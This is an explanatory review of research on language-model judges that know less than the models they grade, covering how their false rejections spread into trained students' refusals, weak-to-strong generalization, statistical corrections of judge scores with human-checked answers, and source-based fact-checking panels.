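Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 were about the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the Qwen judge at its strictest threshold rejected 11 of those answers. The researchers tested the models on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with this judge, it refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, and 1% of the present-day ones. With the other three judges, it refused to give 89–94% of the former-state capitals, and the Qwen student refused 53–82%.

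The student models had retained most of the correct answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama student gave the right capital for 95% of the questions it had refused to answer, and the Qwen student did so for 90%.

A student trained to refuse often might refuse questions about unfamiliar-sounding places regardless of what its judge believed. To measure this effect, the team trained students with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random, often enough to produce about as many refusals as the judge's verdicts had. The Llama student then refused 50% of the questions about former-state capitals, and the Qwen student refused 19%. Strictness and the student's own uncertainty could therefore explain about half of the loss with Llama.

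The researchers also replaced the Mistral judge with fixed lists of verdicts, which they could edit. For Llama the results were as follows:

| Source of the verdicts in training | Rejected, of the 12 former-state answers | Former-state capitals refused | Present-day capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, strictest threshold | 10 | 94% | 6% |
| Copy of its rejections | 10 | 96% | 5% |
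| Copy, edited | 0 | 31% | 1% |
| Copy, edited | 4 | 85% | 5% |
| Copy, edited | 8 | 91% | 2% |
| Copy, edited | 12 | 97% | 1% |
| As many rejections, scattered over the questions | 8 | 95% | 60% |

The edited copies differ in at most 12 of 750 verdicts, so those verdicts caused the difference between 31% and 97%. Each figure is the average of only two runs. The two runs behind the 31% gave 9% and 54%, but every run with all twelve rejected was well above both. The scattered rejections led Llama to refuse capitals of both kinds. Llama seems to have distinguished former states from present-day ones only when the verdicts differed between them.

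The effect does not require a very strict grader. The team repeated the test with a grader that copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the 0.80 threshold. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former states' capitals when this grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. In both cases Llama refused 6–8% of new PopQA questions, so a developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate would have missed the loss.

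At the strictest threshold, Llama also refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama model trained on its verdicts separated the two groups more sharply, refusing 89% and 5% respectively.

Because the team chose the former-states category after noticing the judges' rejections, it tested another category, which asked what country a place was in, on 2,569 new questions. Llama models trained on the strict judges' verdicts declined to answer 83% of the questions they had previously answered confidently and correctly. The rate was 42% for models trained with random rejections and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

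### Which errors reach new questions

To compare different kinds of error, Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A result of 0 means that the student learned the error only for the questions it trained on, and 1 means that the effect was just as strong on new ones:

| Error in the training verdicts | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
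|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted by an arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
| Correct answers rejected on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Wrong answers that one judge accepted and others did not | 0.09 |
| A strict judge's own rejections | 0.17–0.27 |
| Wrong answers that every judge accepted | 0.26 |
| Long wrong answers accepted | 0.67 |
| Correct answers rejected on whole types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

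Errors spread when the student could recognise a pattern in the question or in the form of the answer. For example, if a judge rejects correct answers about former states, the student can apply that pattern to every former state. But if the judge wrongly accepts Lehmann as the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, the student can memorise that answer but learns nothing it could apply to a question about chemistry.

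False rejections do not inherently spread more than false acceptances. The researchers tested whether rejections spread more because they are more predictable, and found no clear difference. The share of correct answers rejected also matters. Rejecting 80% of the correct answers to one type of question raised refusals of new questions of that type by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by 10.

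A student may refuse a question because it was unsure of the answer all along, and judges tend to doubt the same hard questions. Comparing two judges removes this confusion. Take the correct answers to new questions that judge K would reject and judge J would accept, and those that J would reject and K would accept. Then calculate, for the students of each judge:

gap = refusals of answers only K rejects − refusals of answers only J rejects

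contrast = gap among K's students − gap among J's students

Suppose K's students refuse 70% of the answers only K rejects and 40% of those only J rejects, a gap of 30 points. If J's students refuse 60% and 30% of the same answers, their gap is also 30 points, and the contrast (the first gap minus the second) is zero. In that case, the answers only K rejects are harder, and the judges have had no separate influence. If J's students instead refuse 45% and 60%, their gap is −15 points and the contrast is 45 points. The difficulty of the questions cancels out because both groups faced the same ones.

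In the real data, the average contrast was 3 points at the lenient threshold, 15 when judges accepted half of the answers, and 23 at the strictest threshold, where the contrast was positive in 43 of 44 pairs of judges. The method leaves out any doubt that both judges in a pair share. Since the judges rejected many of the same correct answers, the contrast probably understates their influence.

Almost none of the judges' correct knowledge carried over to students' answers on new questions. The baseline was the untrained student, which answered each question 32 times and refused those on which its answers agreed least. Students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and students trained by Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it. Overall, a grader's knowledge corrected about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Rewards can only reinforce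 answers that the student already gives, so a verdict on one fact teaches it little about another.

These results come from experiments with short questions, small student models and a training penalty that kept each student close to its original version. Without the penalty, students changed many more of their answers. The team also considered testing harmless and harmful requests, but trained no models on them because the judges' rejections of harmless replies did not cluster in any category.

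### Random errors and consistent ones

Suppose that a judge makes its errors at random, independently for each answer. On average, a correct answer then earns 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and an incorrect one earns the false-acceptance rate. The difference is the advantage of being correct:

J = 1 − false-rejection rate − false-acceptance rate

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, explains that these errors multiply the learning signal by J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, J is 0.7, and training still favours correct answers. The verdicts carry no information when J is zero, and they favour incorrect answers when it is negative.

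A judge with a mistaken belief can have the same average J as a judge that makes random errors, but a very different effect on training. Suppose J is 0.8 on 95% of questions, but on the other 5% the judge always rejects the correct answer and accepts a wrong one, so J is −1. The average J is still 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.71, but training pushes the student towards the wrong answer on all of that 5%. Repeating those questions reinforces the error, whereas random errors would average out.

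Experiments confirm that models can still learn when many of the judge's verdicts are randomly wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks while varying how often correct answers were marked wrong and wrong answers were marked correct. The best average score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%. Verdicts are completely random when both rates are 50%, so the last score probably reflects mostly what the model could already do before this training. Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences are unreliable.

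Random rejections are more damaging when the student can refuse. Suppose a student is right with probability p, and the judge rejects a random share r of correct answers and every incorrect one. Answering earns p × (1 − r) on average, so it beats the 0.5 for refusing only if:

p > 0.5 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.38, the student should answer only when it is at least 81% sure, and with r at 0.5 or more it should never answer. This may explain a failure in Yue and Vance's experiment when NQ-Open answers were graded by word matching against an answer key instead of by a judge. The word matching rejected 37–39% of the correct answers, across all kinds of question. Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen students refused all of them.

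Consistent grading errors do not always cause measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 programming tasks using the few tests supplied for each, which accept some wrong programs every time. A second copy was trained using a different set of roughly a hundred tests per task. On new tasks, the second copy scored only 0.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on its lead. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real mistakes, so the small gap does not mean that the errors were harmless quirks of the tests.

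The programming result fits the pattern in the factual questions if each weak test accepted different mistakes, with nothing in common that the model could apply elsewhere. Other consistent errors have done more damage. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which consistent false acceptances, unlike random ones, led to anything from stalled progress to collapse. The outcome depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

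This limits corrections based on error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers, estimates the false-rejection rate from those rechecks, and adjusts training for it. But a single rate doesn't indicate that the errors fall mostly on former states, and a language model that shares the original judge's mistaken belief would reject the same correct answers.

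### Students that outperform their supervisor

A model trained on a supervisor's labels does not have to learn the supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model consistently outperformed the small one.

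Their explanation is that the strong model has already learned most of what it needs from its earlier training. The weak labels only have to show it which task to perform. If a model can already tell a true statement from a false one, mostly correct labels may be enough to make it report the difference, even where the labels are wrong.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

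PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a stronger model. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it trained on correct labels, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42.

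On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in ability. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, which is the closest of the three tasks to training a judge.

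Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the weak labels more often than the labels were correct, so they must have repeated some of the errors. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

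To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for trusting its own confident predictions. The quantity that training minimises became:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(prediction, weak label) + α × CE(prediction, student's own firm answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The student's firm answer is its prediction rounded to yes or no, and α sets its weight, up to 0.75 for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that swapping the roles of prediction and label in the cross-entropy also improved results with GPT-2 models.

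Yue and Vance removed the supervisor. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over six combinations of student and dataset, the method scored 0.2 points below training with the real answer key. The students refused to name about 10% of the capitals of former states that they had known, far fewer than with a strict judge.

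Both methods depend on the student's confident answers being right. A student that is confident in a popular misconception would reward itself for repeating it. The Qwen student was overconfident on TriviaQA, where answers that 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed on were correct only 47% of the time. The method fell 3.4 points short of the answer key on that dataset. Requiring 27 matching answers closed the gap, but choosing that threshold required some correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also stresses the need to find out whether the strong model can answer a question correctly.

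### When the student inherits the error

The students' refusals to name the capitals of former states seem to contradict the hopeful results, since those students could also produce the correct answers. The judges in that experiment were slightly larger than the students, so it did not test a much stronger student, which might have copied fewer of the judge's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors. But the two sets of results are compatible if students copy errors that follow a recognisable pattern and not those that look arbitrary to them.

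Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for simple linear students. They split a supervisor's squared error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. In the basic case:

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + A

Here A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student beats its supervisor if the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent is larger than A. In one of the paper's examples, two supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6, because the supervisors' errors lie in different places. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not determine how much a student can learn from it. Language models are not linear students, so the formula cannot predict their error rates, but they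 can plainly represent a category such as "former states".

In the theoretical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student model trained on a weaker model's biased labels does not arrive at the truth, however many labels it receives. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students often did worse than their weak supervisors when the data differed from what the supervisors had been trained on. The paper's method, which learns during training how much weight to give each of several supervisors, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on such data.

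Human supervisors may be easier to imitate than the small models in these experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will be very good at predicting what people think, so one trained on human labels might learn to give the answers people would give, including their misconceptions. They add that the human-written text used to train their strong models probably included many of the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. The image experiment avoided this second problem because the student's earlier training had included no labels.

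A developer cannot always tell from the supervisors' labels which outcome to expect. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the questions, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are identical, and only the correct answers differ. A student's squared error is 3 points lower than its supervisor's in one case and 1 point higher in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, so the developer needs some checked answers.

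## The mathematics of scoring a system that knows more than its judge

Developers usually score a candidate by the share of its answers that the judge marks correct. If the candidate knows more than the judge, this score can be far too low, and a less accurate candidate can score higher. People can correct the score by checking some of the answers themselves. But if the judge misgrades answers at least as often as the candidate gets them wrong, using the judge can reduce the number of answers people need to check by at most half.

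### A judge that accepts only its own answers

A simple model shows how large the error can be. It is an illustration, not a finding from any study. Suppose a judge has no reference and accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own belief. The judge is right about 70% of the questions and the candidate about 90%. Their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they never give the same wrong answer. Multiplying the probabilities gives four outcomes:

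| | Candidate right (0.9) | Candidate wrong (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right (0.7)** | 0.63, accepted | 0.07, rejected |
| **Judge wrong (0.3)** | 0.27, rejected | 0.03, rejected |

The candidate scores 63%, although 90% of its answers are correct. It disagrees with the judge on the other 37% of questions and is right in 0.27/0.37, or 73%, of those disagreements. The judge is right in 19% of them, and both are wrong in 8%. An exact copy of the judge would score 100%, although only 70% of its answers would be correct.

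If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent of a candidate's, the candidate's score is 0.7 times its accuracy. A perfect candidate would score only 70%, but better candidates would still rank higher. The ranking can fail when some candidates have more in common with the judge than others. For example, a candidate that is right 75% of the time, including every time the judge is right, would score 70%, while a candidate that is right 90% of the time with independent errors would score 63%.

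For yes/no questions, the ranking can reverse completely, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove. Suppose that every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. When both are wrong about a yes/no question, they must have given the same answer, so the judge accepts it. Then:

score = judge's accuracy + (1 − candidate's accuracy)

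If a judge is right 70% of the time, a candidate with 80% accuracy scores 90%, one with 90% accuracy scores 80%, and one with 100% accuracy scores 70%.

The researchers also ranked the ten best models on MMLU in July 2024, counting an answer as correct if it matched Llama 3 70B's. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the ranking changed considerably. Llama, one of the ten, necessarily scored 100%. When the researchers instead used labels that were right only 60% of the time but had random errors, the ranking hardly changed. A judge's errors therefore distort a ranking mainly when they favour some candidates over others.

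A judge that usually grades correctly can still rank candidates in the wrong order. If it grades 90% of a candidate's answers correctly, the other 10% could all be correct answers marked wrong or all wrong answers marked correct, so the score could be 10 points too low or too high. Two candidates would have to be more than 20 points apart for us to be certain of their order. Since leading models often differ by only a few points, Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge would need more than 99% agreement with the truth on every candidate to guarantee the right order.

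Real judges are less rigid than the judge in the mathematical model, which rejects every answer to a question it gets wrong. That would give a kappa of 0 on such questions, but Krumdick and colleagues measured kappas slightly above 0. Real judges also accept many answers that they could not have produced, including wrong ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 language models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

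If a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones, a candidate that is right 90% of the time would score about 94%, and one that is right 70% of the time would score about 90%. The stronger candidate's lead shrinks from 20 points to about 4, even though its score is higher than its true accuracy.

### Correcting the score with checked answers

Both kinds of judge can be corrected by the same formula if their error rates are known. Let θ be the candidate's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and t the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The false-rejection rate is then 1 − s, and the false-acceptance rate is 1 − t. The score p consists of the correct answers that the judge accepts and the incorrect ones that it accepts:

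p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(s + t − 1) + (1 − t), and therefore:

θ = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is J, which also determines how much a student can learn from randomly wrong verdicts.

Suppose a candidate is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 75% of its correct answers and rejects 90% of its incorrect ones. The candidate's score is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.685. Correcting for the judge's error rates recovers the true accuracy, since (0.685 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.585/0.65 = 0.90.

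Without correction, scores are too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out when the candidate's accuracy is (1 − t) / [(1 − s) + (1 − t)]. For this judge that is 0.1/0.35, or 29%, so it underrates every candidate more accurate than that. In the belief-matching model, t is 1 and the judge underrates every candidate that gets any answers right.

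In practice, developers have to estimate s and t from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected estimate, the square of its standard error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only when people check more answers, and a low J magnifies all three.

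The alternative is to ignore the judge and use only the human grades. Suppose people check a random 200 of the example candidate's answers, about 180 of which are correct. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the formula estimates the candidate's accuracy at 90% with a 95% margin of error of 9.0 percentage points. The human grades alone give a margin of 4.2 points. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it has to be right about 93% of the time before the formula gives a smaller margin than human grades alone for this candidate. The paper estimated s and t for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough for the formula to improve on human grades alone. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

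### Using the judge's verdicts only as far as they help

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same human grades. It takes the judge's score on all the answers and adds the average difference between the human grades and the judge's verdicts on the answers people checked. In the example, people would find 90% of the checked answers correct and the judge would accept 68.5%, so PPI would add 21.5 percentage points to the score.

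A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human grades and adjusts them by a weighted difference between two of the judge's scores:

estimate = share correct among checked answers + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on checked answers)

If the judge scores all the answers higher than the checked ones, the checked sample was probably unlucky, and the second term raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how informative the verdicts are. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is 0.27. With 200 checked answers and unlimited verdicts, the methods compare as follows:

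| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±9.0 points |
| PPI | ±6.0 points |
| Human grades alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.8 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than the correction formula, as it does in this example. With the best weight, PPI++ is never worse than human grades alone, though here it barely improves on them.

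### When the error rates come from easier questions

The correction formula's advantage over PPI is that developers can reuse s and t for a new candidate without checking any of its answers. But this works only if those rates stay the same, and a judge's mistaken beliefs are a reason to expect them to change.

Suppose the judge in the example accepts 95% of correct answers to questions it can answer itself, but only 45% of correct answers to other questions. On an easy calibration set where it knows every answer, s is 0.95. On a harder test, 40% of the candidate's correct answers are to questions the judge gets wrong, so s is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75. If the developer uses 0.95 for the harder test, the formula gives 0.585/0.85 = 0.69 instead of 0.90. The correction barely changes the original score of 0.685, but it may lead a reader to trust the result more.

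When only s is wrong, the estimate equals the true accuracy multiplied by the true J and divided by the assumed J, here 0.9 × 0.65/0.85, or about 0.69. Overestimating s by the same amount lowers the estimate more when the judge is worse. If s were really 0.35 and the developer assumed 0.55, the estimate would be 0.50.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* claims that its method remains unbiased under distribution shift, when the test answers differ from the calibration answers. The claim covers only shifts in the share of correct answers, with s and t unchanged. In that case the formula has an advantage over PPI. Suppose the developer calibrates on an older candidate that is right 50% of the time, with s at 0.75 and t at 0.9. The judge would score the older candidate at 42.5%, which is 7.5 points too low, so PPI would add 7.5 points to the new candidate's 68.5% and estimate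 76%. The formula would give the correct 90%.

The paper's simulation of distribution shift varies the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75% but keeps s and t fixed. Its test on Chatbot Arena takes the calibration and test answers from the same candidate. Neither shows what happens when a candidate knows things the judge does not. The paper acknowledges that s and t may change with an answer's length or style, or with the type of prompt.

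To deal with such changes, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests dividing the answers into groups, such as short and long ones, estimating s and t in each group, and averaging the corrected results. For mistaken beliefs, the natural groups would be the questions the judge can answer and those it can't. But sorting them this way requires the correct answers, which the developer is trying to avoid collecting. Grouping by the judge's confidence is easier, but it puts the judge's firmest false beliefs in the same group as its firmest true ones.

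### A comparison that came out the wrong way round

The rates can differ between candidates even when the questions are the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but both judges graded its answers much less reliably. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. With Gemma 4 31B, it was 0.18 and 0.53. The estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

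| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction formula, same rates for both candidates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction formula, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both judges scored the better candidate lower. Applying the same rates to both candidates nearly doubled its apparent deficit with Gemma 4 31B as the judge and more than doubled it with Mistral Large. Estimating the rates separately for each candidate removed the false certainty but left intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better candidate but overstated its lead. Mistaken beliefs may not explain why the judges graded Gemma's answers less reliably, but the formula fails whenever s or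 t changes, whatever the reason.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each candidate and not sharing rates if the two values clearly differ. This check requires human grades for both candidates, which is part of the work that sharing rates was meant to avoid. The check can also miss errors in the comparison. On the mathematics questions, the candidates' J values did not clearly differ and Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the formula with shared rates put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, with intervals that excluded zero.

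In a related experiment, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) moved corrections between subject areas, adjusting judges' stated probabilities instead of a candidate's overall score. The only harmful method corrects for a change in the share of correct answers and assumes that the judge otherwise behaves as before. Using the same number of human grades on the new subject worked best. These results are somewhat uncertain because each subject had only 40 questions.

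Reusing error rates can work when the task stays the same. People spent about 200 hours checking five candidates' feedback on the Python programs, and AICET's project used those checks to estimate each judge's error rates. Its method then estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. All the candidates had worked on the same programs, so this does not show that the rates would hold on harder programs.

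### Keeping the error rates within limits

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ, s and t by constrained maximum likelihood. The method looks for the values that together make the human grades and the judge's verdicts most probable, but it only considers values of s and t within limits calculated from the human grades. These limits narrow as people check more answers.

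The limits prevent a small sample from producing implausible error rates, which makes the estimate steadier. They can also bias the estimate, because the standard setting uses 75% intervals, which miss the true rate about a quarter of the time. The researchers accept this bias because the limits reduce the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation.

If someone fixes the rates in advance at slightly wrong values, the random variation shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias remains. For a candidate that is right 90% of the time, a given error in s causes nine times as much bias as the same error in t, because correct answers are nine times as common. Getting the false-rejection rate right therefore matters most for the strong candidates whose correct answers a weaker judge is likely to reject.

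The method calculates the limits from the candidate being tested, which avoids the mistake of taking s from easier questions but requires new human grades for each candidate. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when people had checked few answers. In the main tests, though, the judge was much larger than the model it judged. Llama 3.1 8B judged a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca 7B. The tests therefore provide little evidence about judges that know less than the models they judge.

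### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the human grades

Better statistics can help only partly, because the judge's verdicts contain limited information. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, no unbiased method of combining human grades with judge verdicts can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. This holds even with an unlimited number of verdicts.

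"Accurate" here refers to the judge's grading, not its own answers. The theorem requires the judge's grading accuracy to be at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's accuracy on the questions. It assumes that each answer is graded either right or wrong and that people check a random sample. It covers only methods that use the grades and verdicts without modelling what each question is about.

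The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that gives the smallest variance any unbiased estimate can have. Dorner and colleagues calculate this bound for the case where θ, s and t are all unknown, and find that PPI++ with the best weight already reaches it. With unlimited verdicts, the judge multiplies the value of each human grade by:

1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(s + t − 1)² / [p(1 − p)]

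Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If ρ were 1, a developer would hardly need human grades, and if it were 0, the judge would be useless.

The second part finds the largest possible ρ² for a judge that is no more accurate than the candidate, by maximising it over each of the unknown quantities in turn. The best such judge catches every incorrect answer and makes only false rejections, and it makes exactly as many mistakes as the candidate. If the candidate gives 90 correct answers out of 100, this judge rejects the 10 incorrect ones and 10 of the correct ones. Half of its rejections are therefore wrong. In this best case:

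ρ² = (2θ − 1) / (2θ)

This approaches 1/2 as the candidate approaches perfection, so the multiplier never exceeds 2.

Most judges would save much less. Measuring the accuracy of a candidate that is right 90% of the time to within 2 points takes about 860 human grades without a judge. With unlimited verdicts from different judges, the number falls as follows:

| Judge | s | t | ρ² | Human grades needed |
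|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | about 860 |
| The judge in the worked example | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.18 | about 710 |
| The belief-matching judge | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 | about 700 |
| The best judge the theorem allows | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.44 | about 480 |

The limit is even lower for yes/no questions when the candidate is right on every question the judge gets right. In that case, ρ² is at most 1/9, so 1,000 human grades combined with a judge are worth at most 1,125 human grades alone.

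Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no helps, but the multiplier for PPI++ still cannot exceed 2 under a similar condition. A more accurate judge raises the maximum multiplier, to 4 if it makes half as many mistakes as the candidate.

### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings multiplier for several judges and candidates. On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and an answer again counted as correct if it matched the judge's own. The multiplier stayed below 2, often well below, except when the judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between chatbot replies, it came close to 2 in some cases but never reached it.

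A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects, so the researchers also examined MMLU's 57 subjects separately. When GPT-4 judged Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, both stronger models, the multiplier was below 2 in every subject. With the roles reversed, it exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude was the judge and in one when Llama was. These models are now old, but the limit applies equally to current ones because the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the candidate.

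Larger savings are possible where the theorem does not apply. It does not cover biased methods such as the one from Shen and colleagues, although their gains were modest. It also does not apply when grading is much easier than answering, because the judge can then be more accurate than the candidate. A verified reference answer often makes grading this easy, as the official answers did for GPT-5 on exam questions, but someone has to supply one for every question.

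All these methods also treat the human grades as correct. If the people checking the answers share the judge's mistaken belief, they will reject the same correct answers, and the corrected score will be too low with no sign of a problem. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to human graders as well as models. When crowdworkers grade less accurately than the candidate answers, their grades can replace at most half of the expert ones.

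## Evidence, panels and debate as aids to a less knowledgeable judge

When nobody has a verified answer, a developer can show the judge a source, poll several judges, or have two models debate the answer for the judge. A source that plainly states the fact helps most. Adding judges helps little when they share the same mistakes, and debate helps mainly when the judge can check the debaters' claims.

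### Giving the judge a source

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested a panel of three small judges (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) on short claims from FEVER. This fact-checking dataset supplies evidence for each claim. Each set of claims had 300 true ("clean") claims and 300 "corrupted" versions of true claims. For example, the film *Pacific Rim* came out on 12 July 2013, and the corrupted claim gives 14 July.

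Each judge saw a claim on its own and answered "true" or "false", and the majority verdict counted. The same judges then saw each claim with a trusted passage and answered whether the two were consistent. In a control set, the researchers left the original fact alone and added a numerical contradiction that a reader can spot without any source, such as years in an impossible order. The panel accepted these shares of the claims:

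| Type of corruption | Clean, no source | Clean, with source | Corrupted, no source | Corrupted, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 58% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| Changed name | 64% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Added contradiction (control) | 55% | 100% | 1% | 14% |

Without a source, the panel rejected 36% to 45% of true claims. The prompt required the judges to answer "false" if a claim contained any error. Many of these rejections may therefore reflect doubt about an obscure date rather than a firm belief in a different one. When given the source passage, the judges accepted every true claim.

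In the control, the panel with the source accepted all 300 clean claims, but it also accepted 42 of the 300 corrupted ones, far more than it had without the source. The passages did not mention the added contradictions, so the corrupted claims were arguably consistent with the passages. A judge that only compares a claim with a source may miss a mistake it would otherwise have caught.

FEVER is also an easy case, because the passage usually states the same fact in similar words. Zhou and Lin ran a harder test on SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts of published papers. One false claim says that a protein makes tumours grow, when the paper found that losing the protein does. The average judge accepted 60% of the true claims without a source, 74% with the key sentences and 79% with the whole abstract, so even with the abstract it rejected about one in five.

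### When the search finds the wrong passage

Sources cost more than judge verdicts, so JuryProbe looks them up only for some claims. It first tests the judges on claims with known labels. If they tend to accept the same false claims, JuryProbe sends every claim the panel accepts back to the same judges with a source. This removed all false acceptances of claims with changed numbers or names, and needed 50–62% fewer verdicts with a source than checking every claim that way.

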